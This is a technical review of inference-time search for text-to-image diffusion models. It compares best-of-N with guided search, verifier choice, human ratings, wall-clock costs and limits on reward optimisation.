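*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, July 2026) reports a curve that seems to contradict Riise and colleagues. Its method generates many rough drafts by taking shortcuts inside the generator, picks the most promising one and finishes it at full quality. With ImageReward as the verifier, the ImageReward score rose from 0.331 without search to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then stayed effectively flat for the rest of a 300-second budget. In Riise and colleagues' experiments on Infinity-2B, the same score was still rising after hundreds of images.

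Part of the difference comes from the time axis. Rawal and colleagues plot the score against seconds on a linear scale and process eight candidates at a time. If 300 seconds were enough for 32 batches, the first batch would take up 3% of the axis, and the second half would show a single doubling of the number of candidates. At Infinity-2B's rate, that doubling would add 0.04 points to a score that had already climbed by 0.89, so the second half would look flat.

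But the axis can't explain everything, because five doublings at that rate would still add about 0.2 points, which should be visible. When Rawal and colleagues used a general vision-language model as the verifier, the ImageReward scores of the images it chose did rise gradually on the same axis.

If the scores had a Gaussian tail, the curve would also rise clearly after the first batch. If it shows the single best candidate, a jump of 0.89 from eight draws implies a standard deviation of about 0.63, and a second batch should add another 0.21 points. Rawal and colleagues' general protocol instead uses the average of the four top-ranked images, which makes the plateau more surprising. The top four of eight include some mediocre images, and a second batch would normally replace most of them. With Gaussian scores, that average should rise by almost 0.6 points.

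So the scores in this experiment probably have a much thinner upper tail than those on Infinity-2B. The generator was Wan 2.1, a small video model with 1.3 billion parameters, used here for still images, and the prompts came from GenAI-Bench instead of DrawBench. Perhaps a picture from this generator either fits the prompt or doesn't, and eight attempts usually include one that fits. Further attempts would then add little, though nobody seems to have checked this prompt by prompt.

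Rawal and colleagues blame the verifier, ImageReward. They suggest that it quickly finds a narrow band of images it scores highly and then gives nearly identical scores to everything else. In one example, the prompt was for a plate with two apples and no banana, but the image with the highest ImageReward score contained a banana. That score was an error, but a flat score alone is not evidence of over-optimisation.

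The coarse-noise search by Ye and colleagues averaged 1.79 on FLUX.1-dev, so the plateau is not the upper limit of the ImageReward scale. In a single comparison, *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) reports that earlier methods of optimising the starting noise raised the aesthetic score from about 6 to at most 7.5, while a new method reached around 9. A plateau can mark the limit of a search method, a generator or a set of prompts, and a single curve isn't enough to tell which.

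### What a decisive test would need

Most published sampling budgets cover too narrow a range to tell a logarithm from a power law. Ye and colleagues stopped at 200 pictures in their main experiments, fewer than eight doublings from a single picture, and the curves fitted to Infinity-2B would still be hard to separate at 1,000. At 10,000, the curves predict scores from 0.68 to 0.82, with neighbouring predictions about 0.04 or more apart. Chance variation in an average over 200 prompts should be about a tenth of the smallest gap.

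Such a test is feasible for random search. Generating 10,000 images for each of 200 prompts would take Infinity-2B about 440 hours on one graphics card, and scoring them with ImageReward would take another 14. The same images would also give the curve at every smaller budget. Averaging the maximum score over all subsets of a given size, as Wang and Ying do, uses the images more efficiently than drawing a few subsets at random.

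The researchers should fit each formula to the smaller budgets and then use it to predict scores at the larger ones, as Gao and colleagues did for the gold reward. Fitting all the points at once is much less informative, since four different curves already fit Infinity-2B's points. The test also needs a score that can keep rising. VQAScore and the 0-to-1 score on Wang and Ying's prompts will flatten near 1 under any method, while ImageReward has no fixed maximum.

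Guided search is harder to test because its candidates depend on one another. A smaller search can't be simulated by drawing candidates at random from a larger one, so each budget needs its own run. The rule for setting the number of partial pictures and continuations would also have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the gain from a better design at the largest budget could be mistaken for a steeper curve.

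Human judges could settle the question without relying on a scoring model. With the pandas' spread and a perfect verifier, people would prefer the best of 100 to the best of 10 about 63% of the time, and the best of 10,000 to the best of 1,000 about 59% of the time. If quality grew logarithmically, the two rates would be nearly equal. But reliably telling these cases apart would take nearly 2,000 judgements for each comparison, about forty times as many as Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected for their system of drafts and edits.

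## Do the gains survive a change of evaluator?

Selecting pictures by a score raises that score almost automatically, so the practical case for extra sampling depends on measures not used in the selection. Large human comparisons would be the best test. An easier test is to select pictures with one score and evaluate the winners with others.

Riise and colleagues did this with random search on Infinity-2B. The table shows the average scores of the winning images, each chosen from 390 candidates for a DrawBench prompt.

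| Score used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single picture) | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

Selecting by aesthetic score made the pictures fit their prompts less well, with CLIPScore falling from 0.71 to 0.67. That is a substantial loss, since a version of Infinity with four times as many parameters scored only 0.02 higher than Infinity-2B. Selecting by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score to 5.83. Selecting by ImageReward left both other scores roughly unchanged. For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the picture with the highest aesthetic score had no metallic ring, while the pictures chosen using the other verifiers fitted the prompt better but had badly drawn hands.

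Selecting pictures by their average rank across the three scores raised all three, each by roughly 40 to 60% of the gain from selecting by that score alone. But all three scores were used in the selection, so none can serve as an independent evaluator. This method's ImageReward score was also slightly lower with 195 pictures (1.16) than with 54 (1.21), which suggests that these averages can vary by several hundredths through chance.

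The table also allows a rough estimate of how closely the scores agree. By the earlier Gaussian formula, selecting by one score raises a second score by ρ times as much as selecting by the second score itself, where ρ is the correlation between them. Selecting by CLIPScore raised ImageReward by 0.15, and selecting by ImageReward raised it by 0.58, so ρ is about 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.30 at 54 pictures and 0.35 at 195. For the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, the estimate is −0.2 or −0.4, depending on which score is used for selection. The mismatch shows that the Gaussian assumption doesn't hold exactly, but both estimates are negative, so among pictures of the same prompt, the prettier ones tend to fit it slightly less well.

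These side effects appeared early. With aesthetic selection, CLIPScore had dropped to 0.68 by 54 pictures, and the next 336 pictures lowered it by only 0.01. The trade-off seems to have been present from the start, with no sign of a turning point at large budgets. With CLIPScore selection, ImageReward was 1.08 at 54 pictures, 1.13 at 195 and 1.09 at 390. If the two scores had a constant correlation of 0.3, ImageReward would have risen from 1.08 to about 1.11, too small a change to distinguish from a plateau.

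Stronger search did not make the side effects worse, but it brought little additional benefit on the other scores. With the aesthetic predictor as verifier, beam search over 390 pictures reached an aesthetic score of 7.75, compared with 7.19 for random search. Its CLIPScore was the same, at 0.67, and its ImageReward was higher, at 0.95. With ImageReward as verifier, beam search scored 0.16 points higher than random search on ImageReward, but only 0.05 higher on the aesthetic score and 0.01 higher on CLIPScore.

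### Checking what the picture shows

The aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward are learned scores of the whole picture. T2I-CompBench++ has automated tests for particular features, such as whether each object has the right colour or position. Riise and colleagues used this benchmark to compare verifiers, each time selecting one picture out of 195.

| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Counting |
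|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single picture) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

ImageReward's gains on colour, shape and texture are good evidence that selecting with a preference model can improve pictures in ways a different kind of evaluator can detect. However, it raised the position score by only 0.01, while LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge fit to the prompt, raised it by 0.10 using the same number of pictures. Some of the 195 pictures must therefore have had the objects in the right places, but ImageReward was poor at identifying them.

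With ImageReward as the verifier, switching from random search to beam search at 195 pictures raised the position score from 0.27 to 0.30 and the other scores in the table by at most 0.01. On DrawBench, the same switch raised ImageReward by 0.11. Beam search was still useful because it needed only about half the generator passes, but most of its advantage was on ImageReward, the score it was optimising.

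### Flash-BoN's grid of verifiers and evaluators

Rawal and colleagues tested several verifiers against several evaluators with Flash-BoN, their method, which makes many rough drafts and finishes the best one. When the verifier was also the evaluator, scores improved over generation without search by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore. When a general vision-language model was the verifier, scores on all the metrics improved by 6 to 14%.

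The 270% figure is so large because the starting score was close to zero. ImageReward rose from 0.331 to about 1.22, a gain of 0.89 points. ImageReward's zero is arbitrary, and adding 5 to every score would turn the same gain into 17%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at −0.159 in Guimarães and Perona's tests, so its improvement from best-of-four would be calculated as −512%.

HPSv3 has the same problem. HPSv2 scores are far from zero, so percentages make its gains look small. Selecting the best of four Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) pictures by HPSv2 raised that score from 27.5 to 29.8. This is an 8% gain, but it equals nearly half the range across generators in HPSv2's original comparison, which was about five points. VQAScore has a meaningful zero, but it cannot exceed 1. A 26% gain therefore requires a starting score of 0.79 or lower, and a generator that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 11%.

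Rawal and colleagues also give some results in ImageReward points, which are easier to compare. Pictures selected by HPSv3 scored about 0.65 on ImageReward, a gain of 0.32 points, and those selected by VQAScore scored about 0.59, a gain of 0.26. Each gain is roughly a third of the 0.89 points gained by selecting with ImageReward itself. If ImageReward matched people's taste perfectly, people would prefer the ImageReward selection to an ordinary picture 71% of the time and the HPSv3 selection 58% of the time.

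Selecting with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language verifier, raised ImageReward by 14%, but from a base of 0.331 that is only 0.05 points, much less than the gain from selecting with HPSv3 or VQAScore. This is evidence against Rawal and colleagues' interpretation of the steady 6 to 14% gains as a sign that general verifiers carry over better to other metrics. The ImageReward gain was probably small partly because the verifier rated pictures in whole numbers from 0 to 10. On more than 80% of prompts, several pictures tied for the highest score, and on about 30% at least 20 did, so the final choice was often close to random. Comparing the leading pictures head to head improved the results on all three metrics.

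The timing results for Flash-BoN and best-of-N also show how VQAScore, which was not used for selection, changes with the budget. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the verifier and the small Wan 2.1 generator, best-of-N scored 0.709 after 90 seconds. Flash-BoN scored 0.731 after about 90 seconds, matching best-of-N at 300 seconds. Best-of-N must therefore have gained about 0.022 between 90 and 300 seconds, or about 0.013 per doubling of time. On FLUX.1-dev, best-of-N's score rose from 0.727 at 90 seconds to more than 0.754 at 300.

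This is some of the better evidence that gains continue on a separate evaluator. But the verifier and VQAScore are only partly separate, because both use a vision-language model to judge whether the picture fits the prompt, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. Neither was meant to measure whether people would like the picture.

### What human raters found

Guimarães and Perona had people judge pictures from several search methods, including their own, which starts generating many pictures and drops the weakest early. The 249 raters, recruited through the online platform Prolific, all had experience evaluating AI output. They saw one picture at a time with its prompt and answered yes or no to "Does the image align with the prompt?" Three people judged each of 8,295 pictures, and the majority answer counted. All three agreed on 80.3% of the pictures.

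Three generators produced images for the 553 GenEval prompts using five methods. ImageReward was the verifier throughout, and each search method had as much compute as it takes to generate four images without search. The table shows the share of images that raters judged to fit the prompt.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture | 43.1% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
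| Best of four | 59.4% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Progressive seed pruning | 62.4% | 71.3% | 84.1% |
| FK-Steering | 56.9% | 67.6% | 83.7% |
| DSearch | 51.4% | 64.9% | 82.4% |

Best-of-four clearly passes this test on the two older generators, with gains of 16 and 15 percentage points. The gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was only 4 points, partly because most of its single pictures already fitted the prompt. Best-of-four removed 29% and 32% of the failures on the older generators, and 21% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

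Progressive seed pruning came first on all three generators, but it beat best-of-four by only 1 to 3 points. With 553 pictures per method, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 or 3 points. The consistent order is encouraging, but confirming it would take a larger study.

The results for DSearch, a tree search, are more worrying. It had a higher ImageReward score than best-of-four on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but raters judged that fewer of its pictures fitted the prompt, by 8 points on the first and 3 on the second. DSearch also scored higher than best-of-four on HPSv2, which was not used for selection, so checking the ImageReward result with HPSv2 would have suggested that the gain was real.

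HPSv2 also measures appearance, and the DSearch pictures may have looked better, so its scores were not necessarily wrong. But the example shows that a second preference model can give little reassurance about fit to the prompt. GenEval's object detector matched the raters much better, ranking the five methods in the same order on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and in nearly the same order on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

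Using HPSv2 as the verifier produced a similar conflict. On SDXL, DSearch reached the highest HPSv2 score, 31.1 against 29.8 for best-of-four, but scored lower on GenEval, 58.0% against 61.7%. Guimarães and Perona also grouped pictures by ImageReward and found that GenEval rose with it at first, but much more slowly among the highest-scoring pictures. This is consistent with large budgets mostly adding ImageReward points that no longer reflect a better fit to the prompt.

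The study has two limits as a test of human preference. People judged each picture separately, so there are no win rates between methods. They also answered whether each picture was of good quality, but Guimarães and Perona asked this only to keep complaints about quality out of the first answer and did not report the results.

Human evidence is scarce. Guimarães and Perona believe theirs is the first human evaluation of these search methods for text-to-image generation, and it tests only two amounts of compute, equivalent to generating one picture and four. In the Pick-a-Pic experiment, people compared a single picture with the one PickScore selected from a hundred. The human study of MIRA compared two ways of optimising pictures, and the human study of drafting and editing text compared a full system with a single ordinary answer.

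None of these studies had people compare the pictures selected under two different search budgets. Their results at one, four and a hundred pictures can't be combined into one curve, because the studies used different generators, verifiers and questions. Cost need not prevent a direct comparison, since about 2,000 judgements would be enough to test, say, the best of 1,000 pictures against the best of 100. Guimarães and Perona collected 24,885 ratings.

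### A shared bias towards strong guidance

Without human ratings, most studies rely on preference models as evaluators. *Guidance Matters* (2026), published in February, found a bias that several of them share. It concerns classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

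noise used = noise without prompt + ω × (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

A larger guidance scale ω pushes the picture harder towards the prompt, but very large values produce oversaturated colours and visible flaws. For "An astronaut riding a horse" on SDXL, the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at ω = 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the picture was already getting worse. This 1.15-point rise is about half of what best-of-four gained on HPSv2 with the same generator.

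Averaged over 100 prompts, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore also rose with guidance across this range, but the aesthetic score did not. *Guidance Matters* is inconsistent about PickScore, describing it as free of the bias in one place and subject to it in another.

To show how misleading this can be, the paper introduces a method designed to score well without improving the pictures. It randomly blanks out parts of the prompt to create an extra guidance signal, which has much the same effect as raising ω. On 3,200 prompts, the method beat ordinary SDXL pictures 67% of the time on HPSv2. When the ordinary pictures used an equally strong guidance scale, about 8.3 instead of 5.5, it won only 47%. APG, a method that reduces oversaturation, won only 18% of comparisons on HPSv2 but 51% on the aesthetic score.

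Part of the higher score reflects a real improvement, because guidance makes pictures fit their prompts better. SDXL's GenEval score rose from 55.8% at the usual guidance setting to between 56% and 60% at higher settings.

In best-of-N, all candidates normally use the same guidance scale, so the bias can only act on differences in colour and contrast between seeds. The risk is greater for methods that change the sampling process or adjust the noise directly, since these can produce stronger colours than the generator normally would. ImageReward, HPSv2 and CLIPScore share the bias, so using one to check another would not reveal it.

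### Newer generators

Preference models also become outdated. HPSv3 was trained mostly on pictures from older generators, and *HPSv3++* (June 2026) shows a series of pictures in which HPSv3 scores some poor or off-topic ones above better ones. One series is weak evidence, but the paper also tested HPSv3 on pictures from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. People compared pictures that Qwen-Image made for the same prompt, which is much closer to best-of-N than the usual comparison between different generators.

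HPSv3's scores matched people's preferences in 74.8% of comparisons on appearance and 73.3% on fit to the prompt, compared with 76.9% on its own test set. For ImageReward, the figures were 58.5% and 63.6%. If score and quality are jointly Gaussian, agreement on a fraction p of random pairs corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)). ImageReward's correlations would therefore be about 0.26 for appearance and 0.41 for fit, so selecting samples with it would yield roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the quality gain from a perfect verifier. These estimates are somewhat too low because the human judges disagreed among themselves.

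The test that showed only a small drop for HPSv3 was biased in its favour, because the team discarded any human judgement that both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with. This cut the comparisons of fit from about 145,000 to 95,000 and those of appearance from 164,000 to 117,000. If HPSv3's test results hold for all the remaining pairs, it agreed with only about 48% of the original judgements of fit and 53% of those of appearance, which is about as good as guessing. Many of the discarded judgements were probably mistakes, so HPSv3's real accuracy should lie between these figures and the published ones.

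### Weak visual understanding

Preference models can also fail to recognise what a picture shows. In Winoground, one of the eight caption tests used by Su and colleagues, the two captions contain the same things in different arrangements. CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were right 54 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3 reached 66.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model without preference training, reached 83.4%.

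Across all eight tests, HPSv3 averaged 76.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 89.4%. HPSv3 even did worse than the much older ImageReward at detecting when a caption mentioned something not in the picture (79.9% against 96.1%).

Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and conclude that preference training damaged its visual understanding. *HPSv3++* instead names the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B as the starting point, so part of the gap between HPSv3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may come from differences between the two versions of Qwen. Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence of damage. They trained a smaller Qwen model on ImageReward's preference data and tested it during training. Its visual understanding dropped well below the original model's, even when they restricted how much the training could change.

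They attribute this to the data. The two pictures in a preference pair often differ in style and visible flaws as well as in how well they fit the prompt, so a network can predict many of the raters' choices from appearance alone.

Using a general vision-language model as the verifier avoids this damage, but such a model predicts human preferences less accurately. On ImageReward's test pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched the human choice 56.6% of the time, against 66.8% for HPSv3. Flash-BoN used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its general verifier, which may be another reason its selections gained so little on ImageReward.

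## Does guided search still win when all compute is counted?

Most comparisons between best-of-N and guided search give both methods the same number of function evaluations (NFE), a count that usually leaves out the verifier's work. Many guided searches score unfinished images as well as finished ones, and they have to decode each image from the generator's compressed representation into pixels before scoring it. A comparison at equal NFE doesn't count this extra decoding and scoring.

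Scoring adds little compute when the verifier is small. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, Riise and colleagues measured scoring times of 14 ms per picture for CLIPScore, 19 ms for the aesthetic predictor and 25 ms for ImageReward, while Infinity-2B took about 800 ms to generate each picture. LLaVA-OneVision, the vision-language model that was much better at judging positions, took 500 ms to score one. In best-of-N, scoring would therefore take 3% of the total time with ImageReward and 38% with LLaVA-OneVision.

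Scoring can even take longer than generating. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) reports that FLUX.1-dev takes 13 seconds to generate a picture and that a verifier built on a general vision-language model takes 41 seconds to check it. One check takes about as long as 160 denoising steps but adds nothing to the NFE. To compensate, the paper allows best-of-N 40 pictures per prompt and its own method 10.

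### How scoring costs eat into a search

Yu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, include scoring in their budget formula. Their method, DOG-Trim, starts many pictures at once, scores them after each fifth of the denoising steps and drops the lower half each time. Let c be the cost of scoring a picture as a fraction of the cost of generating one. Best-of-N costs N(1 + c). For DOG-Trim, the formula gives

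N × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16) × (1/5 + c) ≈ N(0.39 + 1.94c)

The table shows how many seeds this schedule could start for the price of best-of-6. The cost ratios come from the timings above.

| Cost of scoring, relative to generating | Example | Seeds started |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counting only NFE | 15 |
| 0.03 | ImageReward with Infinity-2B | 14 |
| 0.63 | LLaVA-OneVision with Infinity-2B | 6 |
| 3.2 | The 41-second verifier with FLUX.1-dev | 4 |

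Pruning tries more seeds than best-of-N only if scoring a picture takes less than about two-thirds of the compute needed to generate it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable for verifiers that need a lot of compute.

They also found that at equal NFE, rollover budget forcing took about 57 seconds per prompt, while DOG-Trim took about 40. Rollover budget forcing scores after every denoising step and handles candidates one after another.

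### A comparison in seconds

Rawal and colleagues ran the broadest wall-clock comparison, giving each method up to 300 seconds per prompt on H200 GPUs for generation, scoring and data transfer. The generators were FLUX.1-dev and the 1.3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan 2.1, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

One study compared best-of-N with three guided methods. Breadth-first search prunes and copies unfinished pictures, depth-first search backs up and tries again when scores are poor, and zeroth-order search looks for better starting noise near the best one found so far. With the small Wan model and the same large NFE budget for each method, breadth-first search was marginally ahead. At equal time, best-of-N beat breadth-first search on all three benchmarks (GenAI-Bench, GenEval and UniGenBench).

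The table gives the GenAI-Bench results, averaged over the whole time budget.

| Method | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | Wan 2.1, 14B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order search | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Depth-first search | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Best-of-N | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Plain best-of-N also beat all three guided searches with every generator on GenEval and UniGenBench, although the closest result was 0.53 to 0.52.

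These averages exaggerate the differences in final quality because they also depend on how soon a method produces its first pictures. On FLUX.1-dev, best-of-N averaged about 0.59 over the 300 seconds, although it scored 0.727 at 90 seconds and more by the end. Its average over the first 90 seconds must have been below 0.3, which suggests that the score counts as zero until the first batch is ready. Breadth-first search probably averaged lower partly because it started late. But on the two larger generators, the guided searches' curves were nearly flat, so more time would not have helped them much.

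The test conditions also put guided search at a disadvantage. The verifier was slow, and FLUX.1-dev normally adds no fresh noise during sampling, so the team had to add some to make copied pictures diverge. Yu and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev scored lower with a noisy sampler than with its usual one, even with three times as many steps. Rawal and colleagues also used a separate GPU for scoring. Best-of-N can generate the next batch while that GPU scores the last one, but guided search has to wait for the scores before continuing.

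Guided search can lose to best-of-N even when scoring is fast. Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of earlier search methods with fast verifiers and a compute budget equal to generating six FLUX.1-dev images. All nine scored below best-of-N on ImageReward (1.31 to 1.38, against 1.39). Lack of variety among the candidates may be part of the reason. In one example from Rawal and colleagues, breadth-first search copied and pruned its eight candidates until they showed nearly identical living rooms. Across their methods and generators, the variety of the candidates had a correlation of 0.75 with the final score.

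### Cheap drafts, one finished picture

Flash-BoN keeps the independent seeds of best-of-N but makes each candidate cheaper. Its rough drafts take three shortcuts:

1. They stop before the last denoising steps.
2. They skip some of the network's layers.
3. At most steps, they predict the output of the remaining layers instead of computing it.

The prediction extends the recent trend. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are a layer's last three outputs, newest first, and the steps are equally spaced, the next output is roughly

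h₁ + (h₁ − h₂) + ½(h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃)

For the values 10, 12 and 15, in order of time, this gives 18.5.

An automatic search, run once for each generator, chooses the settings that give the fastest drafts that still resemble the normal pictures. It uses 120 prompts and takes about three hours. For the small Wan model, it found settings that made drafts roughly four times as fast. Random settings spoiled the drafts so badly that the method averaged 0.55 on GenAI-Bench, well below best-of-N.

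Stopping drafts early contributed little. The drafts run for 48 or 49 steps, which seems to leave only one or two for the final refinement. With early stopping alone, Flash-BoN scored slightly below best-of-N. On FLUX.1-dev, adding layer skipping raised the average from 0.586 to 0.621, and adding prediction raised it to 0.664.

The full method reached best-of-N's 300-second score 3.3 times as fast on the small Wan model and 1.9 times as fast on FLUX.1-dev. Rawal and colleagues also used the drafts to speed up breadth-first search, which raised its average score from 0.49 to 0.55, still well below plain best-of-N.

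### When twenty pictures tie for first place

A larger pool helps only if the verifier's scores can separate the best images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's whole-number scores usually left several images tied for first, and sometimes 20 or more.

When a verifier gives many pictures the same top score, sampling more candidates enlarges the tied group without improving the choice. Suppose quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the verifier correctly gives a 10 to the best 30% of pictures. A random pick from that group is on average 1.16σ above the mean, whether the group has 20 members or 2,000. If the verifier could correctly rank the whole pool, its top pick from 64 pictures would average 2.34σ above the mean.

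Flash-BoN breaks the ties by showing the verifier two pictures at a time and asking which fits the prompt better. Comparing every pair would take too long, so it narrows the pool first:

1. Score each draft from 0 to 10 and keep the top half. The scores also set each draft's initial Elo rating.
2. Compare drafts with similar ratings, using about 1.5 comparisons per remaining draft. Update the ratings and keep the top half again.
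3. Compare every remaining pair and choose the draft with the highest rating.

Rawal and colleagues estimate roughly 1.5 verifier calls per draft. Their default settings imply more, because comparisons in the last round grow with the square of the pool size.

| Drafts | Calls for scores alone | Calls for staged selection | Calls for comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 34 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 232 | 2,016 |
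| 256 | 256 | 2,464 | 32,640 |

Even with the compute for these calls included, staged selection raised the average from 0.652 to 0.666 on the small Wan model and from 0.664 to 0.680 on FLUX.1-dev. At 90 seconds it made almost no difference (0.729 to 0.731 and 0.757 to 0.754), which makes sense because a small pool has fewer ties to break.

Alternatives that used fewer or more comparisons both did worse on a sample of 100 prompts. A knockout tournament needs only one comparison fewer than the number of candidates, but a single wrong judgement can eliminate the best one. Comparing every pair left too little time to generate candidates at small budgets. The same trade-off applied to the verifier's size. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was too inaccurate, while the 72-billion-parameter version was so slow that its results were worse than the 7-billion-parameter version's.

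A continuous score is an alternative to pairwise comparison that makes exact ties rare. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) ask the verifier a yes-or-no question and use the probability of its answer as the score, much as VQAScore does. This takes a single call, but small differences in that probability may be mostly noise.

Their verifier also saves time by scoring the generator's internal values partway through, before the picture is decoded. With a generator that needs only one denoising step, this cut the time to generate and score a candidate from 277 to 102 ms. That allowed four candidates instead of two in 550 ms, and raised the GenEval score from 75.4% to 78.1%. In 1,650 ms, it allowed 15 instead of six, but the gain shrank to half a percentage point. Faster scoring thus helps best-of-N as well as guided search, especially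 when the generator is fast.

### Which advantages survive

Supporters of guided search can reply that a well-designed search needs few compute-intensive scores. Guimarães and Perona provide the clearest measurements. Their seed pruning uses the estimate of the clean picture that each denoising step already produces, so the only extra work is decoding and scoring that estimate. They timed this on an H200 with ImageReward as the verifier.

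| Generator | Best of four | Seed pruning | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.65 s | 2.99 s | 4.70 s |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 12.48 s | 13.74 s | 23.90 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 35.97 s | 37.59 s | 71.71 s |

Seed pruning took 13%, 10% and 5% longer than best-of-four. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, best-of-N could generate about half an extra image in the added time, which would raise its ImageReward score by roughly 0.06 if scores are Gaussian. Seed pruning led by 0.17, so most of its advantage would remain. It also needs more memory, peaking at 13.3 GiB on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 8.3 GiB for best-of-four.

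Another option is to score less often. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, score at only five of 30 steps and gradually reduce the number of candidates from 12 to 4. They report matching best-of-N with nearly half the NFE, but give no times. At a budget of eight pictures, their method needs about 30 more scores than best-of-N. On Stable Diffusion XL, eight 30-step pictures would take about 12 seconds at the speed Guimarães and Perona measured. Thirty more scores would add less than a second with ImageReward and 15 seconds with LLaVA-OneVision, so the method probably keeps its advantage only with ImageReward.

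A small verifier can also score candidates early, leaving the compute-heavy verifier to score only those that remain. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) applies this to image editing and reports about 82% fewer NFE than best-of-N on one benchmark. The method also runs the compute-heavy verifier less often, so it should save time too.

For autoregressive generators, decoding tokens into pictures can take longer than scoring the pictures. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, tested beam search on a generator whose first tokens describe the whole picture roughly and whose later ones add detail. Scoring took a negligible share of the time, but as they scored more often, decoding partial token sequences came to take the largest share. They count each new token and each score as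 one evaluation, so their default beam search uses about as many evaluations as best-of-7. But it decodes about 450 partial pictures, compared with seven full ones for best-of-7. They point out that a faster decoder would remove much of this overhead.

Beam search on Infinity-2B avoids the problem because, like random search, it scores each completed picture once. Reusing the early passes probably saves less compute than the 46% calculated from NFE, because the late passes process far more of the picture and beam search still has to run the last pass for every candidate. If the grid's side length grew in equal steps and compute were proportional to its area, the saving would be about 22%.

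But beam search would win even without that saving. It scored higher on ImageReward with 195 pictures than random search did with 390. Riise and colleagues didn't time the complete searches, but with half as many pictures to generate and score, beam search should also take less GPU time. The same reasoning applies to Ye and colleagues' search over coarse noise, which beat best-of-N when each produced 200 finished pictures.

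The advantage can still disappear for a user with many GPUs. Random search can generate all 390 pictures at once and finish in about the time it takes to make one, while beam search has to complete 13 rounds one after another.

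## Can better preference data or cautious selection move the limit?

The budget at which extra sampling stops helping is not fixed. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger scoring models reached higher gold rewards before over-optimisation set in. How the limit depends on the amount of preference data remained unclear until September 2026, when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model and K is the KL divergence that selection may use up, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

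√min(log M, K)

More sampling raises K, but beyond a certain point only more data can raise the gain.

### Why both terms set a limit

The derivation assumes a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The scoring model learns only from M comparisons between pairs of these answers.

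The K term is the limit on real quality described earlier. A selection method with divergence K can't raise the average gold reward by more than σ√(2K), however good its verifier.

The data term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the selection finds the top answer among about 2pM Gaussian draws. Together, the two limits give

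gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

If p is 0.01, the data term limits the gain to 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7σ with 3 million, so ten times as much data raises the limit by about an eighth.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a selection method can come close to this bound. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and gives their full ranking. About p√(2M) of those answers are relevant, and the method picks the best of these. The square root halves the logarithm, so for large datasets the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about √2. The result has the same form with noisy labels, because with enough comparisons an answer's share of wins still indicates its approximate rank.

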